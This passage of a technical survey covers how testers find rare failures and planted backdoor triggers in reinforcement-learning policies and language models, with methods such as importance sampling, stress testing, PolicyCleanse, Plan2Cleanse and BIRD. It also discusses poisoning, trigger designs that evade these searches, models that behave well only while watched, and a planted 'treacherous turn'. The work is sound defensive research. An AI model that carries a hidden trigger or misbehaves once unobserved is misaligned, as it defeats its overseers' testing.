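The proposal depends only on the relative risks the predictor assigns to different starts, so it stays the same if the predictor overestimates every risk by a factor of ten. Errors in the relative risks make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the predictor never outputs zero.

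They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent must drive a car around a track without hitting a wall, and the start condition is the shape of the track. In the other, a humanoid must remain standing, and the start condition is its pose. They also used the predictor to search for a single failure, running each attempt from the start condition with the highest predicted risk among 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses.

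| Goal | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five agents) | Ordinary episodes | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | With predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | Ordinary episodes | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | With predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For individual humanoid agents, the predictor needed between 19 and 56 episodes to find a failure. When it chose from 100,000 poses instead of 10,000, the median fell from 33 episodes to 11. The savings in time were smaller but still large. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with ordinary episodes, compared with 6 minutes using the predictor plus 70 minutes to train it.

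The predictor makes the search for a humanoid failure about 3,100 times faster but the estimate only 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first failure, so it can succeed even if it keeps returning to one kind of dangerous pose. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, or the large weights of the neglected kinds make it unreliable. Uesato and colleagues take the good estimates as evidence that their proposal covers the possible failures well. This is convincing for failures common enough to affect the estimate, but it is no evidence about a failure that contributes a thousandth of the total, since missing it would hardly change the result.

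The estimates were also good enough to compare policies. Random testing had found no failures in 36 of 50 humanoid policies, so it could not rank them. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues quickly found failures in the weaker policies and selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

A simpler method reruns the start conditions that caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a humanoid failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle the rerun poses but still failed from others.

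Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor underestimates the risk of some dangerous starts. They suggest also running an ordinary test of the same length and using its result if it produces at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Another precaution is to draw half of all conditions from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is at most 6/n.

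### Rare outputs of language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage, but its results help show which assumptions rare-event methods rely on.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one). They fed the models random text and estimated how often the models would choose each of 256 tokens. They used 4.3 billion samples per model and text type to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

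Importance sampling gave the best results. It used the network's gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score. But it can work only if it finds an input that produces the rare output, and Wu and Hilton point out that this makes the task at least as hard as searching for failures.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" also tests activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the rare output. This method records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. The best version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling on the paper's benchmark,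 but the paper describes a case where this kind of reasoning would do better. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input (a scrambled code), finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it never found an input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest events. They applied splitting to the activations, scoring each by how far the target token was ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. Their estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low, and they attribute this to their assumed distribution of activations fitting the real one poorly.

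Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and studied the randomness in a model's responses. They used a less safe version of the same model as the proposal distribution, creating it by shifting the model's internal activations toward harmful behavior. They sampled responses from this version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Their estimates were similar to those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The less safe version plays much the same role as Uesato and colleagues' weaker agents, since it fails more often but, ideally, in the same ways.

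Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with a given harmful behavior. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it to predict the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

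One forecasting method used a test of 900 prompts to predict the risk of misuse across 90,000 prompts, and its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the single worst prompt, it underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

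### When someone planted the failure

Learning from weaker agents helps with the humanoid because a pose that rarely makes the finished version fail makes an earlier version fail more often. A backdoored policy in Colorful Memory already goes to the wrong object almost every time it sees the trigger, so an earlier version can't fail much more often on the trigger. The failure is rare because the environment rarely produces the trigger's wall colors, whichever version of the agent is running. Uesato and colleagues trained their humanoid predictor on 200,000 episodes. That many episodes of Colorful Memory would have only a 2% chance of including the nine-square trigger. They would include the three-square trigger about 900 times, enough to learn from, but a far shorter ordinary test would probably reveal that trigger anyway.

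Another problem is access to weaker versions of the policy, which someone who downloads only the finished policy doesn't have. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset can save earlier versions, but has to run them separately to collect episodes because offline training produces none. Training a weaker agent on clean data wouldn't help, because that agent would have no backdoor. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like those of the related agents.

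This approach might still work for triggers that are rare because the policy is skilled. In CartPole, Zhang and colleagues' trigger is a cart position that a good policy seldom reaches. A less skilled version would reach it more often, and if that version already contained the backdoor, the predictor could learn which starting states lead there. None of these studies tried this.

Cross-entropy and splitting face a different difficulty, because they need a score that shows how close an episode came to failure. In Colorful Memory, suppose a score showed how many of the nine squares had the trigger color. A tester could start with any coloring, try the other five colors on each square in turn, keep every change that raised the score, and find the trigger in at most 46 episodes. Without such a score, finding it by drawing random colorings takes about 10 million episodes on average. If the backdoor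 responds only to the exact pattern, an episode with eight correct squares looks the same as one with none, since the agent reaches the right object in both.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same all-or-nothing definition of a backdoored policy as Guo and Huang, which rules out near misses. But BAFFLE's tolerance for noise and the misfires in Colorful Memory show that real backdoors are less precise. Even when the agent still picks the right object, its network might give the wrong turn a slightly higher probability as the colors approach the trigger. A tester who can read the action probabilities could use the wrong turn's probability as a score. However, an attacker who trains on near matches works against this, and it is unclear how much of the increase would remain.

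Importance sampling doesn't need near misses if the proposal is good, but a bad proposal can be very misleading. Suppose the tester's proposal produces the nine-square trigger a hundred times less often than the ordinary environment does. Only about one in a million tests of 1,000 episodes would then include the trigger. In that test, the failure would have a weight of 100, giving an estimated failure rate of 10%. The estimator is unbiased, because the average over all possible tests is the true rate of 1 in 10 million, but nearly every tester would report zero. The standard error, calculated from the same results, would also be zero, so the estimate would look perfectly precise. If the proposal never produces the trigger, the estimate and its standard error are always zero.

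A tester who has no idea which coloring is the trigger can't solve this by designing a better proposal. The probabilities of all 10,077,696 colorings add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and the average probability per coloring stays at 1 in 10,077,696. If the tester knows which nine squares matter, they can avoid repeats by trying the colorings one by one. This gives a 95% chance of finding the trigger within 9.6 million episodes, compared with 30.2 million for random sampling with repeats.

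A broader proposal distribution helps much more when the environment produces some conditions far less often than others. For models that might behave well only while they appear to be in training, Wu and Hilton suggest constructing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident.

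In CartPole, the cart normally starts near the center of the track, and the episode ends if it moves more than 2.4 units to either side. If the tester instead starts the cart at a random position between these limits, about 40% of episodes begin in Zhang and colleagues' trigger region, more than 0.5 units to the right of center. But the ordinary environment never starts an episode there, so the usual weighting gives any failure in those episodes a weight of zero. The resulting estimate is correct for how often ordinary episodes start in the region and fail, but that is the wrong quantity when an attacker can push the cart. The tester should therefore look at every failure before weighting it.

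Extrapolation works no better if the failure is sudden. With Jones and colleagues' method, a tester could measure the probability of a wrong turn for 1,000 random colorings, fit a line to the ten highest values, and extend it to 10 million colorings. Those ten values would almost certainly come from ordinary mistakes. If they are all small, the line will predict a small value for the worst coloring, although the true value is close to 1. Activation extrapolation has a similar weakness because it assumes that rare activations continue the pattern of common ones. An attacker who trains a separate response to the trigger may break that pattern.

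### Recovering triggers with splitting

One result seems to contradict this pessimism. In *REStore*, Le Roux, Kallas and Furon (2024) used multilevel splitting, under the name importance splitting, to detect backdoors in image classifiers and reconstruct their triggers. They tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and faces. The method works without access to the network's weights, using its raw scores, its probabilities, or only its top label. It then uses the recovered trigger to clean incoming images.

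This kind of search for a planted trigger relies on feedback about whether a candidate is getting closer, and an image classifier provides more of that feedback than Colorful Memory does. A tester can add the same candidate pattern to many different images and count how many the network then assigns to the same class. A pattern that resembles part of the trigger may change a few labels, and a closer match may change more. The count therefore provides a graded score even if the network returns only a label for each image.

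*DeBackdoor* (2025), another method for finding triggers without looking inside the network, relies on the same kind of information. It starts with broad templates for possible triggers and searches them for the trigger with the highest attack success rate, which it smooths so that the search can detect partial progress. *DeBackdoor* reports almost perfect detection across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets. This result supports the idea that backdoors in classifiers often respond to imperfect copies of their triggers, and it also suggests that the search depends on a suitable template.

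Some of this could carry over to policies. For a trigger such as a white square in a camera image, the tester could add candidate squares to thousands of stored observations and count how often the policy switches to the same action. Each check takes one run of the network instead of a whole episode. The wall colors in Colorful Memory would be harder to test because the agent has memory, so the tester would have to replay a sequence of altered observations to see which way it turns.

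Chen and colleagues classify REStore as a defense against triggers that alter the observation, and note that Le Roux and colleagues studied it in supervised learning. They don't list it as a defense against triggers made up of an opponent's moves, which may take tens or hundreds of steps. Earlier moves in such a trigger change what the policy sees later, so a tester can't simply paste the trigger onto stored observations.

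Recovering a trigger also differs from estimating a failure rate. Splitting produces a probability for both tasks, but in trigger recovery it is the probability that a random pattern from the tester's own distribution sets off the backdoor, which may have little to do with q. For someone worried about an attacker, the recovered pattern is more useful than either number, because they can put it into the environment and watch what the policy does.

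## Searching the environment for states that make a policy fail

A tester who only wants to know whether a policy can fail badly can choose the test conditions most likely to make it fail and stop at the first such failure. This targeted search doesn't require estimating a failure rate or correcting one with importance sampling weights. The tester controls part of a simulation, such as the start state, disturbances like wind and sensor noise, or an opponent's actions, and sees only how the policy behaves. How long the search takes depends less on the reach probability than on whether the tester can learn from unsuccessful attempts where to look next.

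### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search itself as a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent works against the system under test by choosing a disturbance x_t at every step. Its task is to find the most likely path to a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

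Here p(x_t | s_t) is the ordinary probability of the disturbance x_t in state s_t, and E is the set of failure states. Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driving policy could avoid the crash.

The second agent receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

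where R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the path's probability. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more probable one. A tester who has no miss distance can use a large constant penalty instead, but then the search gets little information from runs that don't fail.

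Many simulators don't let the tester see or set their internal state. For these, Lee and colleagues control only the random number generator's seed at each step. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state, so the search can go back to a promising point and try a different continuation. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more runs on branches that have scored well, while occasionally trying neglected ones. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, by searching for near mid-air collisions in encounters between two or three planes. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the approach to self-driving cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

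Preferring likely failures is sensible when searching for accidents but unhelpful when searching for backdoors. Once the search has found a failure, it looks only for more probable ones. If a policy has both ordinary weaknesses and a rare trigger, the search will tend to return an ordinary weakness.

In Colorful Memory, the task with the colored corridor, the method has almost no information to guide its search. All wall colorings are equally likely, so the probability term favors none of them, and an exact backdoor provides no miss distance. Choosing seeds doesn't help either. Tree search is good at reaching a rare event through a series of less rare steps, but this environment sets all the colors at the start of the episode, so a new seed is no more likely to produce the trigger than an ordinary episode.

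A variant called differential adaptive stress testing may be better suited to finding backdoors. It runs two systems in parallel simulations and rewards the search when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. A tester could compare a downloaded policy with an older or weaker one from a trusted source. This would filter out crashes that neither policy could avoid, though the search would still need a way to get closer to the trigger.

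### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software testing method that starts with inputs that work, changes them at random, and keeps the changes that produce new behavior. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) adapts this method to policies. It alters start states, runs the policy from each, and keeps an altered state if it lowers the return or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. In 12 hours it found more than 80 crashes for each policy tested, including policies for driving and aircraft collision avoidance.

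*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian et al., 2023) describes STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to recombine parts of earlier episodes. STARLA selects which combinations to pursue partly by using a learned model that predicts failures.

Both methods work well when a policy gets gradually worse as conditions get harder. A car that nearly leaves the road on one bend will probably leave it on a slightly sharper one. But with an exact trigger, the return stays the same until the whole pattern is in place, so it can't guide the search toward the trigger. Looking for unfamiliar states doesn't narrow the search much either, because almost every wall coloring is unfamiliar.

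### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Two other methods target backdoors, mainly those planted by the attack in *BackdooRL* (2021). In this attack, two simulated robots compete, and a sequence of movements by one triggers the backdoor in the other. The attacker trains one policy to win and another to lose as fast as possible, then trains a single network to imitate both.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a policy does badly for some time after such a trigger has activated it. Activated policies collected noticeably less reward than benign ones against opponents that stood still or moved at random, even though nobody was attacking them. The difference was hard to see in the first few steps but clear after about 40.

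Their method uses this delay. The tester freezes the suspect policy and trains an opponent against it in two phases:

1. The opponent acts for 10 steps in games between humanoids, or 40 steps in a race between four-legged "ants". At each step, its reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward.
2. The opponent stands still for 50 steps while the tester adds up the suspect policy's rewards. If the policy does badly enough, the opponent gets the usual reward for winning the game. Otherwise, it gets the penalty for losing.

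A humanoid fails badly enough if it falls over. For ants, the loss has to be an outlier, at least four times the normal spread from the median. In tests on a humanoid, detection improved as the second phase got longer and was best at 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 benign policies for each type of robot and game. They repeated the search with 500 random seeds, each fixing the starting conditions for one search. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of seeds led to a trigger for backdoored ant policies and at least 36.6% for backdoored humanoid policies, while no seeds did for benign policies.

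A single success is enough to flag a policy, so a tester can make up for a low success rate by using more seeds. If each seed has an independent 11.6% chance of success, 25 seeds give a 95% chance of at least one. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues detected all of the backdoors with just three seeds. The lower rates probably come from variants of the attack in which the activated policy stands still or moves at random instead of losing deliberately. These variants cause fewer defeats, and the search finds their triggers less often.

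### Searching the opponent's moves directly

*Plan2Cleanse*, by Chen and colleagues, searches directly through sequences of opponent actions, again with Monte Carlo tree search, instead of training an opponent network. Each branch of the tree is one action, and a sequence's score is the negative of the suspect policy's discounted return.

A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so the search can't list all the actions. It sometimes draws a new one at random from the whole range. Otherwise it draws from the actions that are closer to the best one so far than to any other already tried at that point. The tree stores the best score found below each branch instead of the average, which makes sense when one successful sequence is enough. Finally, the tester replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

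Chen and colleagues tested this on races between ants and between humanoids, and on a simulated mobile phone network. In the network, the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power, and the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone. They trained ten backdoored policies per environment and sorted the network backdoors by how readily they respond to the trigger. The table gives the percentage of 500 seeds for which each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes:

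| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high response | Network, moderate response | Network, minimal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 58.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

Ordinary play never triggered a backdoor, as we would expect from the coupling argument if the reach probability is small. The upper bound we can put on that probability depends on how much the episodes within a seed differ. If all 500,000 episodes were independent, the 95% bound would be about 1 in 167,000. If the 1,000 episodes for each seed were nearly identical, there would be only 500 independent trials, and the bound would be about 1 in 167.

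The comparison with PolicyCleanse depends partly on the number of episodes. Guo and colleagues reported about 80% for the humanoid race, but after 3,000 episodes instead of 1,000. Plan2Cleanse also takes fewer simulation steps per trigger, averaging 46 for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse.

The last column is the most worrying for a tester, because PolicyCleanse finds the least responsive backdoors for only 12.1% of seeds. The standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points suggests that its success varies widely from policy to policy. Running more seeds helps if every search has a 12.1% chance of success, but not for a policy on which every search fails.

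### Why random movements work on ants

Random actions find a trigger for 58.6% of ant seeds but only 3.0% of humanoid seeds. If every episode has the same chance of success, about one random episode in 1,100 sets off an ant backdoor, compared with one in 33,000 for a humanoid. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a more constrained range of motion, so random movements are more likely to resemble the trigger.

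The rule for accepting a trigger might also contribute. For a humanoid, the sequence has to make it fall, which is easy to recognize. For ants, Chen and colleagues accept a sequence if its loss of return is an extreme outlier compared with the losses from 500 random sequences. If these losses followed a normal distribution, about 1 random sequence in 31,600 would pass by luck, and 3% of seeds would produce a false trigger within 1,000 episodes. A distribution with more extreme values would produce more false triggers. But the full Plan2Cleanse procedure found no triggers in benign policies, so luck probably explains only a small part of the 58.6%.

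Whatever the reason, the ant results show why a search method needs random search as a baseline. PolicyCleanse's 59.5% would look respectable without it.

### How precise these triggers are

A search succeeds within 1,000 episodes only if it gets useful feedback or if many different sequences set off the backdoor. The second condition seems to matter a great deal, because Plan2Cleanse still found triggers for nearly all seeds in both races when Chen and colleagues removed all rewards except +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

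They also measured how far the sequences they found were from the attacker's original trigger. In the humanoid race, the average distance was 8.9, compared with 12.7 for a benign policy's movements. For ants, the distances were 4.5 and 5.6. They interpret this as evidence that the search rediscovered the planted backdoor instead of an unrelated weakness. However, the sequences are only 20% to 30% closer to the trigger than benign movements are. A comparison with movements that defeat a benign policy would have been more convincing.

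The same distances show that an opponent can activate these backdoors without copying the trigger closely. Guo and colleagues similarly found that in the sumo game, almost any movements noticeably different from normal play were likely to activate the backdoor. The high detection rates in the table therefore apply to backdoors that inexact triggers can activate. An attacker can make the trigger much more precise by training on near misses, as Ashcraft and colleagues did in Colorful Memory, and neither method has been tested on such a backdoor.

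### KataGo

A search can find severe failures in policies that nobody has tampered with. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponent could query KataGo's network while planning its moves. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

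The opponent plays Go poorly by normal standards. Its best-known strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger. Human experts learned to use this strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs. Millions of games of self-play made KataGo extremely strong on average but did not remove the weakness, presumably because good players rarely create such positions.

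Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix this weakness in three ways: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training against a series of new opponents, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

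To a tester who sees only the policy's behavior, this weakness looks like a backdoor. It almost never appears in ordinary games, but a particular sequence of moves reliably triggers it and leads to a disastrous loss.

### Planted or ordinary

A tester who finds a failure still has to work out whether somebody planted it or it is an ordinary weakness. The cause may hardly matter for the decision to deploy, since an attacker can exploit either kind of failure. But if somebody planted it, the developer should stop using data from the supplier responsible and suspect other policies trained on that data. An ordinary weakness calls for more or better training.

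Checking whether a policy keeps failing after its opponent stops acting can help distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary weakness. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents that beat normally trained policies in simulated robot games, including one that Guo and colleagues later used. PolicyCleanse still found no triggers in benign policies, probably because its opponent acts for only 10 to 40 steps and then stands still. An opponent that exploits an ordinary weakness usually has to keep exploiting it, whereas a BackdooRL trigger switches the policy to losing behavior that continues by itself. The check is less useful if the first mistake is irreversible, because a humanoid that has fallen over, for example, stays down regardless of why it fell.

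Testing the same moves against an independently trained policy can also help show whether a failure was planted. The KataGo attack carries over to other Go programs, which suggests a weakness in how such programs learn. A planted trigger should have little effect on a clean policy, as in Colorful Memory. But a failure that doesn't carry over isn't necessarily planted, because a weakness can also be specific to one training run.

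The tester can also examine how specific the failure is. Accidental failures tend to have a recognizable cause, such as poor visibility or an awkward pose, and become less likely as conditions improve. A failure under only one arrangement of wall colors is hard to explain without an attacker, because the colors have nothing to do with the task.

Reese and colleagues describe an attempt in the US program on backdoors to produce a "treacherous turn", philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an agent behaves well only until its observers can no longer stop it. The researchers built simple environments with a signal that stood for an observer, and set the rewards so that misbehaving after the signal disappeared would earn more reward. Ordinary training never produced the turn, but it was easy to plant through poisoned data or imitation. This suggests that sharply conditional misbehavior is more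 likely to be planted deliberately than to arise from ordinary training, at least in small networks and simple tasks. The experiments are weak evidence about more capable agents.

Reese and colleagues accept that the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one is unclear. They see an advantage in this, because some methods developed to find backdoors can also find and fix safety flaws.

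### Testing single states instead of whole episodes

All of these searches run the policy for many steps per attempt. A tester who can feed observations directly into the network can often learn the same thing from one or a few observations, without waiting for the environment to produce the right situation or simulating its consequences.

In Colorful Memory, the tester could run the policy once to the end of the corridor, save its memory, and then show the policy the last few observations with different wall colors to see which way it turns. Trying the patterns for the nine squares one by one takes at most 10,077,696 queries, or half as many on average. A computer that handles 10,000 queries per second would get through all of them in 17 minutes. A physical robot that takes one minute per episode would need 19 years.

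This assumes that the tester knows which nine squares matter. A tester who doesn't know can color all the walls at random in each query, which tests one pattern for every possible group of nine squares at once. Whichever nine squares the attacker chose, 30.2 million random colorings give a 95% chance of hitting the trigger and take less than an hour.

The tester needs to know that the trigger consists of wall colors and roughly how many squares it covers. Each additional square multiplies the number of queries by six, so a twelve-square trigger would take 216 times as long to find as a nine-square one, or about a week. If the trigger were the length of the corridor, recoloring walls would never reveal it.

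Knowing the type of trigger can make an apparently impossible search trivial. The trigger in LavaWorld is a numerical change that never occurs in ordinary episodes. But Ashcraft and colleagues either added a whole number between 20 and 200 to every value or multiplied every value by a whole number between 10 and 24, which gives only 196 possible triggers. A tester who thought to try them all could finish in a few hundred episodes.

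The task with wandering blocks is similar. Ashcraft and colleagues note that blocks can stand around the robot in practically infinitely many ways, so brute force is unlikely to find the trigger. That is true of blocks that wander at random. But a tester who can place two blocks would have only 36 directions to consider, or 630 pairs, if the policy ignored how far away the blocks are and tolerated errors of up to five degrees in their direction.

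Testing single states also has drawbacks. A changed action may not be harmful, and a policy can recover from one bad action, as BAFFLE's robots often did. In the robot games, the activated policy's losses became clear only after dozens of steps. An obvious compromise is to find suspicious patterns with single-state queries, which take little compute, and then run full episodes with those patterns to measure the damage.

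Chen and colleagues look for triggers in single Atari images. They divide an image into 49 cells, paint over each cell in turn, and check whether the policy changes its action. If exactly one cell makes a difference, that cell gets a vote. When about 100 of 1,000 images contained a trigger, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the trigger's location, depending on the trigger's shape. Few images produced a vote, though, and the result for one trigger shape is based on 15 votes. With a benign policy and the same kind of images, only 18 images produced a vote, and no cell got more than 9 votes.

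This check works only on images that already contain the trigger, so ordinary episodes are not a useful source. A developer who trained on a poisoned dataset could run a similar check on the training data, which at least is certain to contain the trigger because the attack relies on it. Chen and colleagues tried the check only on Atari images, and a trigger spread over several sensor readings would need a different way of covering up parts of the observation.

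### What a search needs

Most of these methods need a simulator. Chen and colleagues argue that this requirement is increasingly realistic because companies already build detailed simulations of robots, factories and phone networks for other purposes. But a simulator can leave out the detail that the attacker used to trigger the backdoor. For example, if every simulated wall is the same shade of gray, the search can't find a backdoor that responds to wall color.

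The search also relies on a measurable drop in reward. In the phone network, Chen and colleagues found triggers less easily when phones were close to a base station, because the strong normal signal masked the damage. For phones far away, Plan2Cleanse succeeded for 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse for 40%. If the harmful behavior doesn't lower the reward at all, the tester has to define it separately. Chen and colleagues do this for humanoids by checking for falls, but testers can't write a check for a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

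Finally, a search can find a trigger only if the trigger is in the space being searched. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* points out that a defender doesn't know the trigger's specification, so it isn't clear what to look for. A search over an opponent's movements won't find a trigger in the color of the floor. Testing every combination of trigger types quickly becomes impossible, and the attacker needs only one type that the tester left out. Methods that examine the network instead of searching the environment try to avoid this problem.

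How much a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on how likely the search was to find the trigger if there was one. Suppose a tester believes there is a 1% chance that a policy contains a backdoor, runs one search, and finds no trigger. If any backdoor would be like those in Chen and colleagues' humanoid race, where Plan2Cleanse succeeds for 99.7% of seeds, the probability falls to 0.003%. If it would be like their least responsive network backdoors and the tester uses PolicyCleanse, the probability falls only to 0.88%. If the trigger would lie outside the search space, the probability stays at 1%, no matter how long the search runs.

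## Reading triggers from the network, and what no test can find

A tester who has the network's weights can use an optimization algorithm to search for a small change to the observation that makes the policy act very differently, and then judge whether that change is suspicious. Researchers call this trigger reconstruction.

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, looks for backdoor triggers in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. A backdoor lets a small trigger do this for the attacker's class, so that class needs a much smaller patch than the others, and the tester flags the network if one patch is unusually small. To apply the method to a policy, testers treat each action as a class. This makes sense only if the policy chooses from a short list of actions and the trigger always leads to the same action.

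### BIRD

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, designed a reconstruction method for policies. It uses a second network, the value network, which many training algorithms produce along with the policy and which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from a given state. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training typically gives the agent a high fake reward for taking the harmful action when the trigger is present. The value network learns from the same rewards, so it predicts a high return whenever it sees the trigger. BIRD therefore searches for a change Δ that raises the predicted value, although the real trigger lowers the actual return. In simplified form, it solves

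$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,Q(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta))\,\big] - \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta) - \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta)$$

where the average is over states that the policy visits in ordinary episodes. The penalty R₁ keeps the change small, and R₂ favors compact patches over scattered pixels, because known triggers of this type are small and compact. The search tries out changes and reinforces those with a high predicted value. It doesn't follow the value network's gradients, since that could produce a pattern that fools the value network but has no effect on the policy's actions.

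The tester then runs the policy with and without the reconstructed change and compares the actual returns:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average return with } \Delta - \text{average return without } \Delta}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}$$

BIRD flags the policy if φ is −0.9 or lower. A clean policy should pass. Its value network learned from untampered rewards, so a change that raises the predicted value should either help the policy or make little difference.

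Chen, Guo and colleagues tested this on nine combinations of attack and task, with five backdoored and five clean policies for each. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged policies that have a backdoor) and recall (the share of backdoored policies that get flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. For three of the combinations, they also tried judging the same reconstructed triggers by size, as Neural Cleanse does:

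| Task | F1, judged by loss of return | F1, judged by trigger size |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| Team combat game, policies trained with the algorithm COMA | 1.000 | 0.347 |
| You Shall Not Pass (two simulated humanoids) | 0.667 | 0.263 |

If each score comes from a single pass over the ten policies, 0.909 means BIRD found all five backdoors and raised one false alarm. But a rule that flags every policy would score 0.667, so the result for You Shall Not Pass doesn't show that BIRD can tell the two groups apart in that game. The threshold may be part of the problem, because the attacker's own trigger lowered the win rate in this game from 52.8% to 16.5%, a drop of 69%. Even a perfect reconstruction of that trigger might not reach the 90% loss threshold.

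The comparison with trigger size is also less convincing than it looks. Chen, Guo and colleagues say they carefully tuned the size threshold and report the best result. But a very high threshold would flag all ten policies and score 0.667, which is better than all three of their scores. Either something restricted the tuning, or they calculated the scores differently.

In Space Invaders, BIRD's F1 score stayed between 0.833 and 1 across different trigger shapes, trigger sizes and amounts of poisoning. The lowest score corresponds to two false alarms among the five clean policies. BIRD raised no alarm on these same five policies in the standard set-up, and it judges each policy separately, so its search apparently gives different results from run to run. A tester should run it several times.

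A false alarm may still point to a real problem, because BIRD flags a clean policy only if a small patch destroys most of its return. Reese and colleagues call this kind of weakness a natural trojan.

BIRD's main weakness is its reliance on the value network. Someone who publishes a policy can leave the value network out or, as Chen, Guo and colleagues point out, attach a clean one to make the attack harder to detect. The penalties also assume a small, compact patch. The nine wall squares in Colorful Memory, which a policy with memory sees over several steps, are a different kind of trigger, and *BIRD* tests nothing similar.

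### Starting from failed runs

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the tester has no clean environment and that the attacker may already be using the trigger. Its method examines runs in which the policy failed. It fits a model that predicts a run's outcome from its individual steps, and uses that model to identify the steps that contributed most to the failure. At those steps, it hides as much of the observation as it can without changing the policy's action. Whatever remains visible is probably the trigger.

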